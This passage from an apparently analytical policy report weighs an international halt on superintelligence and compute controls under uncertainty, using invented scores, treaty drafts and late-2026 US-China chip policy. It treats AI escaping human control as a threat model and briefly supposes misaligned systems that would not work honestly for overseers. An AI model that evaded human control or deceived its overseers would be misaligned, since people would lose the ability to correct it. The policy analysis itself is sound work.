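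The parties may agree more about what they want to avoid than about what they expect. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful agency as they live alongside it and competing powers remain stable enough to make that possible. A loss of control to AI would violate the first condition, and so would lasting repression by the governments enforcing a halt. Someone who accepts that condition therefore has reason to include both scenarios in the analysis.

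Analysts can also postpone the argument about plausibility, as in RDM, by first working out which probabilities would change the decision. Let p be the probability of "fast progress, control unsolved" and r the probability of lasting repression, and suppose that the other three original scenarios share the remaining probability equally. Compared with the package, the halt gains 60 points in the dangerous scenario, loses 80 under repression and loses an average of 20 in the others. It has the higher expected score when

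60p > 80r + 20(1 − p − r), or p > 0.25 + 0.75r.

If repression is impossible, the halt is better once the dangerous scenario has a probability above 25%. If repression has a probability of 10%, the threshold rises to 32.5%. People can use this result without agreeing on exact probabilities. Someone who puts the dangerous scenario at 40% and someone who puts it at 60% can both support the halt in either case, and someone who puts it at 5% can see how much their estimate would have to rise before they supported it.

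Analyzing a real policy means considering more combinations of events than anyone could work through by hand. A conflict over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could involve a blockade or an invasion, the chip factories might or might not survive, and the United States might or might not have stockpiled chips. Some people who work on AI policy therefore want to build an open computer model that think tanks could adapt. It would use existing RDM software to generate tens of thousands of futures. For AI policy, this kind of work is still largely a proposal.

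A good model could help evaluate policies that change which scenario occurs. Modellers could specify how hard AI is to control, how easily a country can hide a training run and whether rivals tend to match one another's restraint, rather than assume an arms race at the start. The simulation would then produce a race in some runs and cooperation in others, depending partly on the policy being tested, so the score for a halt would include its effect on rivals.

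Analysts can leave out bold options however many futures they simulate, so someone would still have to add the halt to the model as an option. If think tanks all relied on the same model, they could also all miss the same event. Think tanks that plan separately tend to make different mistakes, so one may be ready for an event that surprises the others.

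## Whether a binding international halt is robust across scenarios

To test a halt, an analyst needs to know what governments would be agreeing to, and two drafts set this out in detail. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) develops the plan further and was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

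### What states would promise

Both drafts ban superintelligence. They also ban the work leading up to it, because nobody knows exactly which step would produce it. States would prohibit training runs above a limit slightly below the scale of leading models in 2025, keep large groups of AI chips where inspectors could monitor them, and outlaw research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect. People could still use existing AI models.

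The drafts differ mainly in who is in charge. The table also uses details from MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the later one.

| | *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Parties** | Any state may join | The United States and China first, then as many others as possible |
| **Who decides** | A 15-member council, usually by majority, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | A council of the United States and China, by unanimous agreement |
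| **Duration** | Unlimited | Until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly decades |
| **Exemptions** | Small training runs, and larger ones for purposes such as medicine if two-thirds of the council agree | Small training runs, and specialised ones that a technical body authorises |
| **Withdrawal** | 12 months' notice, and the state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters | 12 months' notice, while the others make sure the state cannot go on to build superintelligence |

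Enforcement is much the same in both. If there were credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, even one that had never signed, other states could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

Neither halt would lapse if governments failed to renew it, although both drafts require a review every three years. Under the treaty that accompanies the book, a majority of the council could raise the training limit if the agency's technical staff proposed it. The MIRI draft would let either the United States or China block a change. Withdrawing would do little to free a state from the halt, because the state would lose the means to build advanced AI. The MIRI draft would therefore be even harder to relax than the whaling moratorium.

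Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They suggest lifting the halt once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence. They also want strong protection against misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to continue development.

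### When a moratorium comes out ahead

In 2024, three AI governance researchers compared a global moratorium with two other strategies. In cooperative development, companies and governments keep building AI while they strengthen defences and agree on safety rules. In strategic advantage, one country or a small alliance tries to build advanced, aligned AI before anyone else. The researchers assumed that all three were feasible and asked how the choice between them should depend on how hard alignment is and how soon AI will transform society.

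Cooperative development did best if transformative AI was more than 20 years away, however hard alignment was, and also over shorter periods if alignment was easy. Strategic advantage did best if AI was coming fairly soon and alignment was easy or moderately difficult. The moratorium did best if alignment was very hard, unless AI was decades away. The researchers added that a moratorium might be necessary if AI was coming extremely soon, even with easy alignment, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse.

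This comparison identifies the best strategy for someone who already knows which scenario is real. A critic replied that even a modest chance that alignment is hard favours a moratorium, because misalignment would do far more harm than delay. The critic made an exception for anyone who believes a moratorium has a reasonable chance of preventing safe AI forever. The researchers agreed that a calculation using the full range of probabilities would probably favour the moratorium more than their comparison had.

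We can work out how much the exception matters. Suppose a catastrophe scores 0 and safe superintelligence without delay scores 100. Let h be the probability that carrying on ends in catastrophe, q the probability that the halt never ends, v the score of a world that never builds superintelligence, and c the cost of a halt that does end. If nobody breaks the halt and it ends only when superintelligence is safe, it has the higher expected score when

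100h > q(100 − v) + (1 − q)c.

The table shows how high h must be if a temporary halt costs 5 points.

| Chance that the halt is permanent | If a world without superintelligence scores 60 | If it scores 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | Above 5% | Above 5% |
| **25%** | Above 14% | Above 26% |
| **50%** | Above 23% | Above 48% |
| **100%** | Above 40% | Above 90% |

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. On these numbers, a 10% risk justifies the halt only if the halt has less than about a 14% chance of becoming permanent, or less than about 6% for someone who thinks a world without superintelligence is worth only 10. The critic's argument is therefore strong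 if governments can reliably end a halt, but much weaker otherwise.

### If AI turns out to be safe

If AI progress slows without any intervention, the halt prevents little. People keep the AI they have and lose only the modest improvements that companies would have made, but governments still pay for inspections and AI companies still lose business. The size of the loss depends on how soon governments realise that they can relax the rules. A halt makes the slowdown harder to detect, because it bans the experiments that would show whether progress had stalled. Inspectors could still get some evidence by testing the smaller models that developers were allowed to train.

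The halt does the most harm if progress would have been fast and researchers would have solved the control problem anyway, because people then wait longer for medical advances. The conditions for lifting the halt add to the delay. If researchers found a reliable method of control in the second year, and governments wanted to see it work for another five, the halt would last seven years.

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would still be useful in this scenario. An aligned superintelligence could give its owner unrivalled economic and military power, and they expect that between one and ten people would control it on the present course. A halt would give governments time to decide who should have that power and to prepare for mass unemployment and misuse. An analyst who finds this convincing should score the halt above the 55 given for this scenario in the earlier worked table. The score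 also depends partly on what "control solved" means, since an owner could use a system that always obeys them to harm other people.

### If nobody can control it

Most of the case for the halt comes from the scenario in which progress is fast and the control problem remains unsolved. In that scenario, the halt is worthwhile even if it doesn't lead to a solution, because it prevents the catastrophe for as long as it holds. But if researchers make no progress on the control problem, governments must either keep the halt forever or accept the original danger. Alignment research therefore has to continue. The ban on research makes this harder, because some experiments that would help researchers understand advanced systems would also help them build one. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* lets the council exempt safety evaluations, but a cautious council might exempt too few.

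Some AI companies hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research, which would favour stopping later, when the systems are more capable. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to create. Such systems might also be misaligned, and people would then need a way to get honest work out of them. Bostrom's timing model also favours a late pause, but Scher and colleagues want to stop before a dangerous system exists. Once one does, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train.

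The disagreement is partly about whether governments could stop in time. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop a dangerous ability. Unlike a plan to stop now, a plan to stop at the last safe moment depends on that prediction.

### Secret cheating

Earlier security agreements suggest that some states would cheat on a halt and that inspectors might not be the ones to catch them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international arrangements for controlling weapons and sensitive technology. The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections, and secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. Iran was subject to nuclear inspections, but an Iranian opposition group revealed the country's secret nuclear programme in 2002.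 Inspectors then investigated and found that Iran had broken its obligations.

The MIRI draft would provide for whistleblower protections and interviews with researchers, and would leave the United States and China free to use their own spies. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so a government could try to keep track of them.

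Detection does not have to be perfect if cheating is slow. Suppose inspectors and spies have a 30% chance of discovering a secret project each year. A project that takes two years has a 49% chance of remaining hidden until it succeeds, while one that takes five years has a 17% chance. A halt that limits a cheat to few chips and researchers would slow the project, making it more likely that somebody will notice in time. But a secret project would also escape outside safety checks, and the states that had obeyed the halt might lack the advanced AI needed to defend themselves.

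The Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it and North Korea left it. A halt on superintelligence might not survive even one such failure, so *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets a stricter standard, under which no state may build superintelligence even once.

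Leaders who think superintelligence would kill them along with everyone else have no reason to cheat on a halt by building it in secret, but leaders who think their own scientists could control it have a very strong reason, because everyone else's compliance would leave them without competitors. A halt is therefore easiest to enforce among governments that already accept the argument for it. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders who suspect another country of running a secret project may eventually have to either tolerate that risk or leave the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

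### Refusal by a major power

A halt without one of the leading countries gains very little time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two powers could put great pressure on smaller countries by offering them access to AI for permitted uses and threatening sanctions, but neither could put the same pressure on the other.

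*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cites sabotage and air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents for using force, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The treaty's members would promise not to treat a properly limited attack as aggression, but a country that had refused to join would not have made that promise. Bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed state could start a war that killed more people than many AI accidents would. The threat of force may deter a small state from building superintelligence, but it does not solve the problem of a major power that refuses to join.

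A major power can also join and later stop cooperating, sometimes over an unrelated dispute. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, giving Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. Both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but without inspections neither could easily check the other's compliance. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after a change of president. An AI agreement between the United States and China could break down over Taiwan or trade.

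One protection is to make the halt binding only if both countries join. The table below compares this conditional halt with one that its members begin regardless of who refuses. It separates the earlier scenario, in which a rival evades the agreement, into cheating and refusal, and assumes that both countries join in the first four scenarios.

| Invented scores | No-regret package | Halt regardless of who joins | Halt only if the US and China join |
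|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | 82 | 60 | 60 |
| **Fast progress, control solved** | 100 | 55 | 55 |
| **Control unsolved, everyone complies** | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| **Control unsolved, one state cheats** | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| **Control unsolved, a major power refuses** | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| **Worst score** | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| **Largest regret** | 60 | 45 | 45 |

Minimax regret still favours a halt of either kind. Maximin now favours the package, but by only one point over the conditional halt. That point represents the loss from failed negotiations.

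The halt is not strictly robust, because its outcome is close to catastrophe if there is cheating or refusal. But the package's outcome is also close to catastrophe in those scenarios, as well as in the one where everyone would have complied with a halt. The regret result depends most on the scenario in which control is solved. If the halt lasted so long that its score there fell below 40, its largest regret would exceed 60, and the package would have the lower maximum regret.

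### Trying for an agreement and failing

These scores are mostly for an agreement already in force. A government choosing a policy today can only try to get one, and may fail.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, uses game theory to examine the race between the United States and China. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In Root's model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike intensifies the competition. Adding dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

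A small example with invented numbers shows how a shared danger can change the game.

| Result for the United States | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **The United States sabotages** | 4 | 1 |

China faces the same choice, so both countries choose sabotage and get 1 each. Now suppose that the race continues unless both cooperate, and that it carries a risk of catastrophe that costs each country 2. The United States then prefers to cooperate if China cooperates, because it gets 3 rather than 2, but it still prefers sabotage if China chooses sabotage, because it gets −1 rather than −2.

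The shared danger makes an agreement possible but does not guarantee it. Each country has to believe that the danger is real and that the other will keep its promise. Scientific evidence can help convince them of the danger, and inspections can help them trust each other's promises, so a campaign for a halt that offers only one of these is likely to fail.

Whether an attempt is worthwhile also depends on the cost of failure. If an agreement in force would gain G points over the alternative, and a failed attempt would lose F, trying is worthwhile when its chance of success is above

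F / (G + F).

If G is 12, the attempt needs only about a 14% chance of success when F is 2, but a 50% chance when F is 12.

The 2024 paper comparing the three strategies argues that F could be large, because the most cautious developers might slow down while others carried on, and lose the lead they needed to build defences. It calls a half-successful moratorium the worst of all worlds if alignment is feasible. This is a serious objection to a country or company stopping alone in the hope that others will follow, but a much weaker one to negotiations in which nobody stops until everyone does.

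Some of the work would be useful even without a halt. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes early cooperation on verification, safety standards and defensive technology as "zero-regret options". It also argues that no country can be confident of winning the race, and that a country that believed it was losing might take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones. If that is right, the alternative to negotiating is more dangerous than it appears, which makes G larger.

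These steps have some drawbacks, so they are not quite free of regret. Inspectors can learn commercial and military secrets, and Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly for that reason. A government can also use talks to delay other measures. But these drawbacks are small compared with those of a halt.

### Deciding whether to sign

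A president or prime minister asked to sign a halt agreement would have to judge technical arguments about systems that do not yet exist. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check whether a decision-maker understands enough to make such a choice. They tried it on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI system to write its code, and then on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the uncertainty and stakes are much greater.

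Under this method, analysts set out the decision, the system and the case for safety, and explain why their understanding of each is good enough. They identify simplifications in the argument and ask whether these are close enough to the truth for the decision. The decision-maker then has to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

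Engineers can often base a safety case on measurements of the system. For an argument about superintelligence, Barrett and colleagues expect to rely more on theory, which still has to be grounded in fact. They found the method could be applied to both cases but have not yet tested whether its checks on a decision-maker's understanding work in practice.

Their approach suits robustness analysis because it would make a leader identify the assumption the choice depends on. For the halt, that might be that China would comply, or that governments would lift the halt once it was safe. A leader who refuses to sign should have to do the same, since continuing AI development also rests on an untested assumption.

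### The politics in late 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Since then, governments and companies have taken several smaller steps. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so it lacks the binding force central to a halt agreement.

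The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Before a November summit in Shenzhen, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The two countries had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

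Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's official news agency as saying Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. A rule about military decisions would not stop anyone from training a more capable system.

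Trump has sent mixed signals about going further. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that both leaders want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if regulation would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also said that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence). VOA reports that he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. In Congress, Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

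These steps resemble the start of a route to a halt that MIRI suggests, in which the two governments first make simple joint commitments and open secure channels between senior officials. But the steps could also be all that either government wants, since an incident channel is as useful to countries that intend to keep racing as to those that intend to stop.

Neither the United States nor China has offered to stop, so refusal by a major power is a realistic scenario for now. This makes an attempt at a halt agreement less likely to succeed soon, and it gives any country that wants a halt a strong reason to make its own participation depend on American and Chinese participation. MIRI expects that political will could appear quickly after a crisis or a near miss, but developers would continue to train new systems while governments negotiated inspections, exemptions and a way to end the halt.

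## Whether compute controls are robust across scenarios

Both draft halt agreements depend on inspectors being able to find and monitor AI chips. A government can adopt compute controls without waiting for a treaty. It can choose controls that only collect information or ones that would stop the largest training runs.

### Why chips are a point of control

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to keep from anyone, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why chips are easier to govern. Large training runs are easy to detect, because they take thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Suppliers can refuse to deliver chips. Officials can measure computing power and check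 what companies report. A few companies dominate the main steps of chip production, including making the machines that print the finest circuits, so a few governments can influence nearly the whole supply.

Sastry and colleagues also list weaknesses of compute controls. Better algorithms and hardware let developers build equally capable models with fewer resources. Some dangerous models, such as specialised military ones, may need little computing power. The controls also give the countries they target a reason to smuggle chips or make their own.

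Compute controls are also limited because a trained model is a file that other people can copy and run on far fewer chips than developers needed to train it. The controls therefore work best on models that have not yet been trained.

### Four measures, from mild to drastic

Registration is the mildest measure. Data centres and developers above a set size report how many AI chips they hold and how much computing their largest training runs use. Governments could pool these reports in an international registry. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that the country's data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Companies must do some paperwork, and a leak could show rivals where a country keeps its computing power. A legislature can repeal the rule at any time, but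 it cannot recover leaked information.

Location verification checks that a chip is still where its seller was allowed to send it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, told some cloud companies outside the United States to install its tool for this. The tool uses data from the server and the delay in its communications (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because a signal in optical fibre travels only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore within five milliseconds of the request, the chip must be within about 500 kilometres, which rules out China. A smuggler cannot speed up the reply, so the remaining way to cheat is to copy the chip's digital identity onto a machine in the approved place.

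Nvidia's tool covers more than 100,000 chips, and the company also plans physical inspections. It has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Customers bear some expense and must trust the supplier with information about their systems, but they can uninstall the software if the policy changes. The method's main weakness is that a chip's location does not show who is using it. A chip can stay in an approved Malaysian data centre while a Chinese company trains a model on it over the internet. Inspectors would ideally check what the chip is computing without seeing the customer's code or data. Sastry and colleagues discuss such monitoring, but warn that some proposals for governing compute still need fundamental research.

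Export controls go further by forbidding sales to certain buyers or requiring a licence for them. They cost the exporting country revenue and invite retaliation. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the latest American rules could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, although Nvidia expects unmet demand elsewhere to make up the difference. China has threatened countermeasures. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until late November.

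A government can repeal export controls, but it cannot fully reverse their effects. Tightening them gives the targeted country more reason to build its own chip industry, which remains after the controls end. If the government relaxes them, it cannot recall the chips that are then exported, and those chips will work for years.

The drastic measure is a hard cap on training, which forbids any run that uses more than a fixed number of operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. Sastry and colleagues describe ways to enforce one, such as physically limiting how many chips can be networked together or requiring several parties to approve a large run before it starts. A cap rules out everything that larger models would have provided and removes much of the value of data centres built to train them. A legislature could lift it in a day and developers could soon resume larger runs, but capabilities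 could then jump, as they could after a halt.

### Export policy in late 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Demand then moved to neighbouring countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers, and Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres there, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes.

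In December 2025, President Trump loosened the controls by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip from its older Hopper generation. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold to US customers for domestic use, and the chips had to pass independent US tests. Eligible chips also faced a 25% tariff.

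By the end of May, the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to a congressional committee cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). But in July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). This time the obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to use Chinese processors. By the time it let some H200s in, Chinese chips had already taken the market, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

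In November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, and several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting summarised in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On 17 November, Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the US government still bans exports of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

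Meanwhile, the Commerce Department restricted the rental of computing power. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts using them for such customers. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. The department had previously advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside export controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

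The same rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) still argues that the long-term trend is towards tighter control. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that in early December Congress was considering bills to require location tracking, pressure allies that sell chipmaking equipment to China, and give legislators more say when a president loosens the rules.

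Chinese companies have evaded the controls, but the controls still appear to hurt them. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. It also quotes Tencent's president saying that the new rule "sets everyone back in China." The controls can hurt even companies that evade them, because smuggled or rented chips are probably more expensive and less reliable than chips bought openly.

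The H200 sales also show how a government can lose a point of control. We cannot tell how much of China's chip industry exists because of the controls, since Beijing wanted self-sufficiency anyway. But Beijing refused most of the chips when Washington offered them, so a promise to lift the controls is now a weaker bargaining tool than it was in 2022.

### How better algorithms erode a cap

A cap limits computation, but governments care about capability, and better algorithms produce more capability from each operation. If algorithms become r times more efficient each year, a cap fixed at C operations permits, after t years, a model that would once have needed

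C × rᵗ operations.

If r = 3, then after three years the cap permits systems that would once have needed 3³ = 27 times the capped amount of computing. If r = 6, the multiple is 6³ = 216. Doubling r therefore makes the three-year multiple eight times as large.

Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ operations and each chip usefully performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a reasonable figure for an H100. A run at the cap then takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days. Three years later, a developer could train an equally capable model in the same time on about 1,100 chips if r = 3, or about 130 if r = 6. To hold capability constant, a government would have to keep lowering the cap, and its inspectors would have to watch many small sites as well as a few very large ones. The American threshold for rented computing has the same problem. After three years, 750 chips would match about 20,000 today if r = 3, or about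 160,000 if r = 6.

Estimates of r vary widely. In 2024, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, with a likely range of five to 14 months. That makes r about 2.8, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. Over three years, a cap erodes by a factor of about 23 at the central estimate, 6 at the slow end and nearly 150 at the fast end. A 2025 analysis by the institute gave somewhat higher rates.

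A cap could itself reduce r. Researchers at MIT found in 2025 that much of the measured improvement comes from methods that help mainly in very large training runs, and that small models had improved far more slowly. If that is right, a low cap would lose its effect more slowly than these figures suggest. Developers would also have less chance to test new methods at scale. But AI systems could increase r by taking over more of the research, and a cap on training would not stop companies from using existing systems to do this.

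Open-weight models also weaken compute controls, because anyone can download their trained parameters and use a capability without training anything. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, while the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. A rule that keeps a dangerous capability inside a few companies may therefore work for less than a year, unless it also restricts what other developers publish.

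### Is a delay of a few months worth buying?

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor build on this erosion to argue that nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands, is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear nonproliferation took inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent chokepoint in AI, where the main techniques are well known and rival states can match the leading models within months.

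Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government determined to prevent the spread of AI capabilities would have to keep adding restrictions. It would need to control open-weight models and paid access to closed ones, then perhaps license each new release or limit where researchers can move. Each step would give officials more power over what people may build and publish. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop. They also warn that one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat the controls, and that the damage would be greater if governments had relied on them instead of strengthening their defences.

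Compute controls resemble earlier restrictions that governments later abandoned. The United States once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, as they did in their earlier essay. Software companies dealt with past waves of cyberattacks through better testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. Governments can counter biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

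The argument is stronger for finished models than for training. Chips are a physical bottleneck for training frontier models, as Sastry and colleagues show, but restricting them does little to stop people from copying a finished model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call chip export controls a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree.

American policy partly fits the prediction of growing demands. Officials first restricted chip sales, then restricted sales abroad to companies headquartered in China, and now regulate rented computing in other countries. But the government also loosened the rules in December 2025, so escalation is not inevitable. It happens only if a government keeps its original goal as that goal becomes harder to reach.

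The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a delay of a few months can be valuable if people use it. They partly accept this, writing that evaluations before release could give defenders more time to prepare. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in software, and defenders who get it early repair 20% of the remaining flaws each month. After four months they have repaired 59% of them, so attackers who then obtain a similar open model can find fewer than half of the original flaws. If the defenders repair nothing, the delay only postpones the attacks. Resilience and delay therefore depend on each other, which is a problem for both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has been poor at the coordinated work that resilience requires.

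Whether the delay is worthwhile also depends on the cost of enforcing the controls. Suppose the delay brings a benefit worth 10 points a year, while the cost of enforcement starts at 2 points a year and doubles annually. The controls are worth having for three years, but in the fourth they cost 16 points, which is more than the benefit. A government could accept Narayanan and Kapoor's account of erosion and still adopt the controls, provided it was prepared to drop them when the cost exceeded the benefit.

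This reasoning is about misuse, where defenders can fix the weaknesses attackers would exploit. It applies less well to the risk of a system escaping human control. A few extra months reduce that risk only if researchers can use them to make the system safe or governments can use them to agree on a longer halt.

### The four measures across scenarios

The invented scores below show how much each measure improves or worsens the outcome compared with having no compute controls. The speed of progress and relations between the United States and China are separate questions, so the table covers each combination of the two. "Fast progress" means that dangerous systems arrive before anyone knows how to control them. In a race, the United States imposes the cap alone.

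| Invented scores | Slow progress, race | Slow progress, cooperation | Fast progress, race | Fast progress, cooperation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No compute controls** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| **Registration** | −1 | −1 | +3 | +8 | 32 |
| **Location verification** | −2 | −1 | +4 | +8 | 32 |
| **Export controls** | −5 | −10 | +12 | −4 | 44 |
| **Cap on training** | −20 | −15 | −10 | +40 | 22 |

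Registration and location verification are close to no-regret policies. They fail the strict test by a point or two when progress is slow, because companies then comply with rules that protect against very little. Even then, the reports would help show that progress had slowed. Both measures are most useful when governments cooperate to limit training, because those governments need to know where the chips are.

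Export controls help in the race scenario, where progress is fast and the United States and China are rivals, because they slow China down. In the other scenarios they reduce sales and goodwill for little gain. The table also leaves out their effect on which scenario occurs. If controls lead China to retaliate and to treat AI as a contest it must win, they make the race more likely, and that is the only scenario in which they look good. An American official could reply that the race is already under way, and that China will negotiate seriously only if it expects to fall behind. The score for export controls depends heavily on which of these views is right.

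The cap is drastic and does harm in three of the four scenarios, but it has the lowest maximum regret because it prevents so much damage in the fourth. Its largest regret is 22, in the race, where the United States gives up its lead and China continues. A cap that takes effect only if China adopts one too would score 0 in both race scenarios, and its largest regret would be 15.

Better algorithms can overturn this result by eroding the cap's benefit. If the benefit under fast progress and cooperation falls from 40 to below 30, registration has a lower maximum regret than the American cap. The conditional cap keeps its lead until the benefit falls below 23. Governments could preserve the benefit by lowering the cap every year, but they would need a good estimate of r to set each new limit and a register that already included the smaller clusters that limit would cover.

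## Preparing a drastic move now and making it on a trigger

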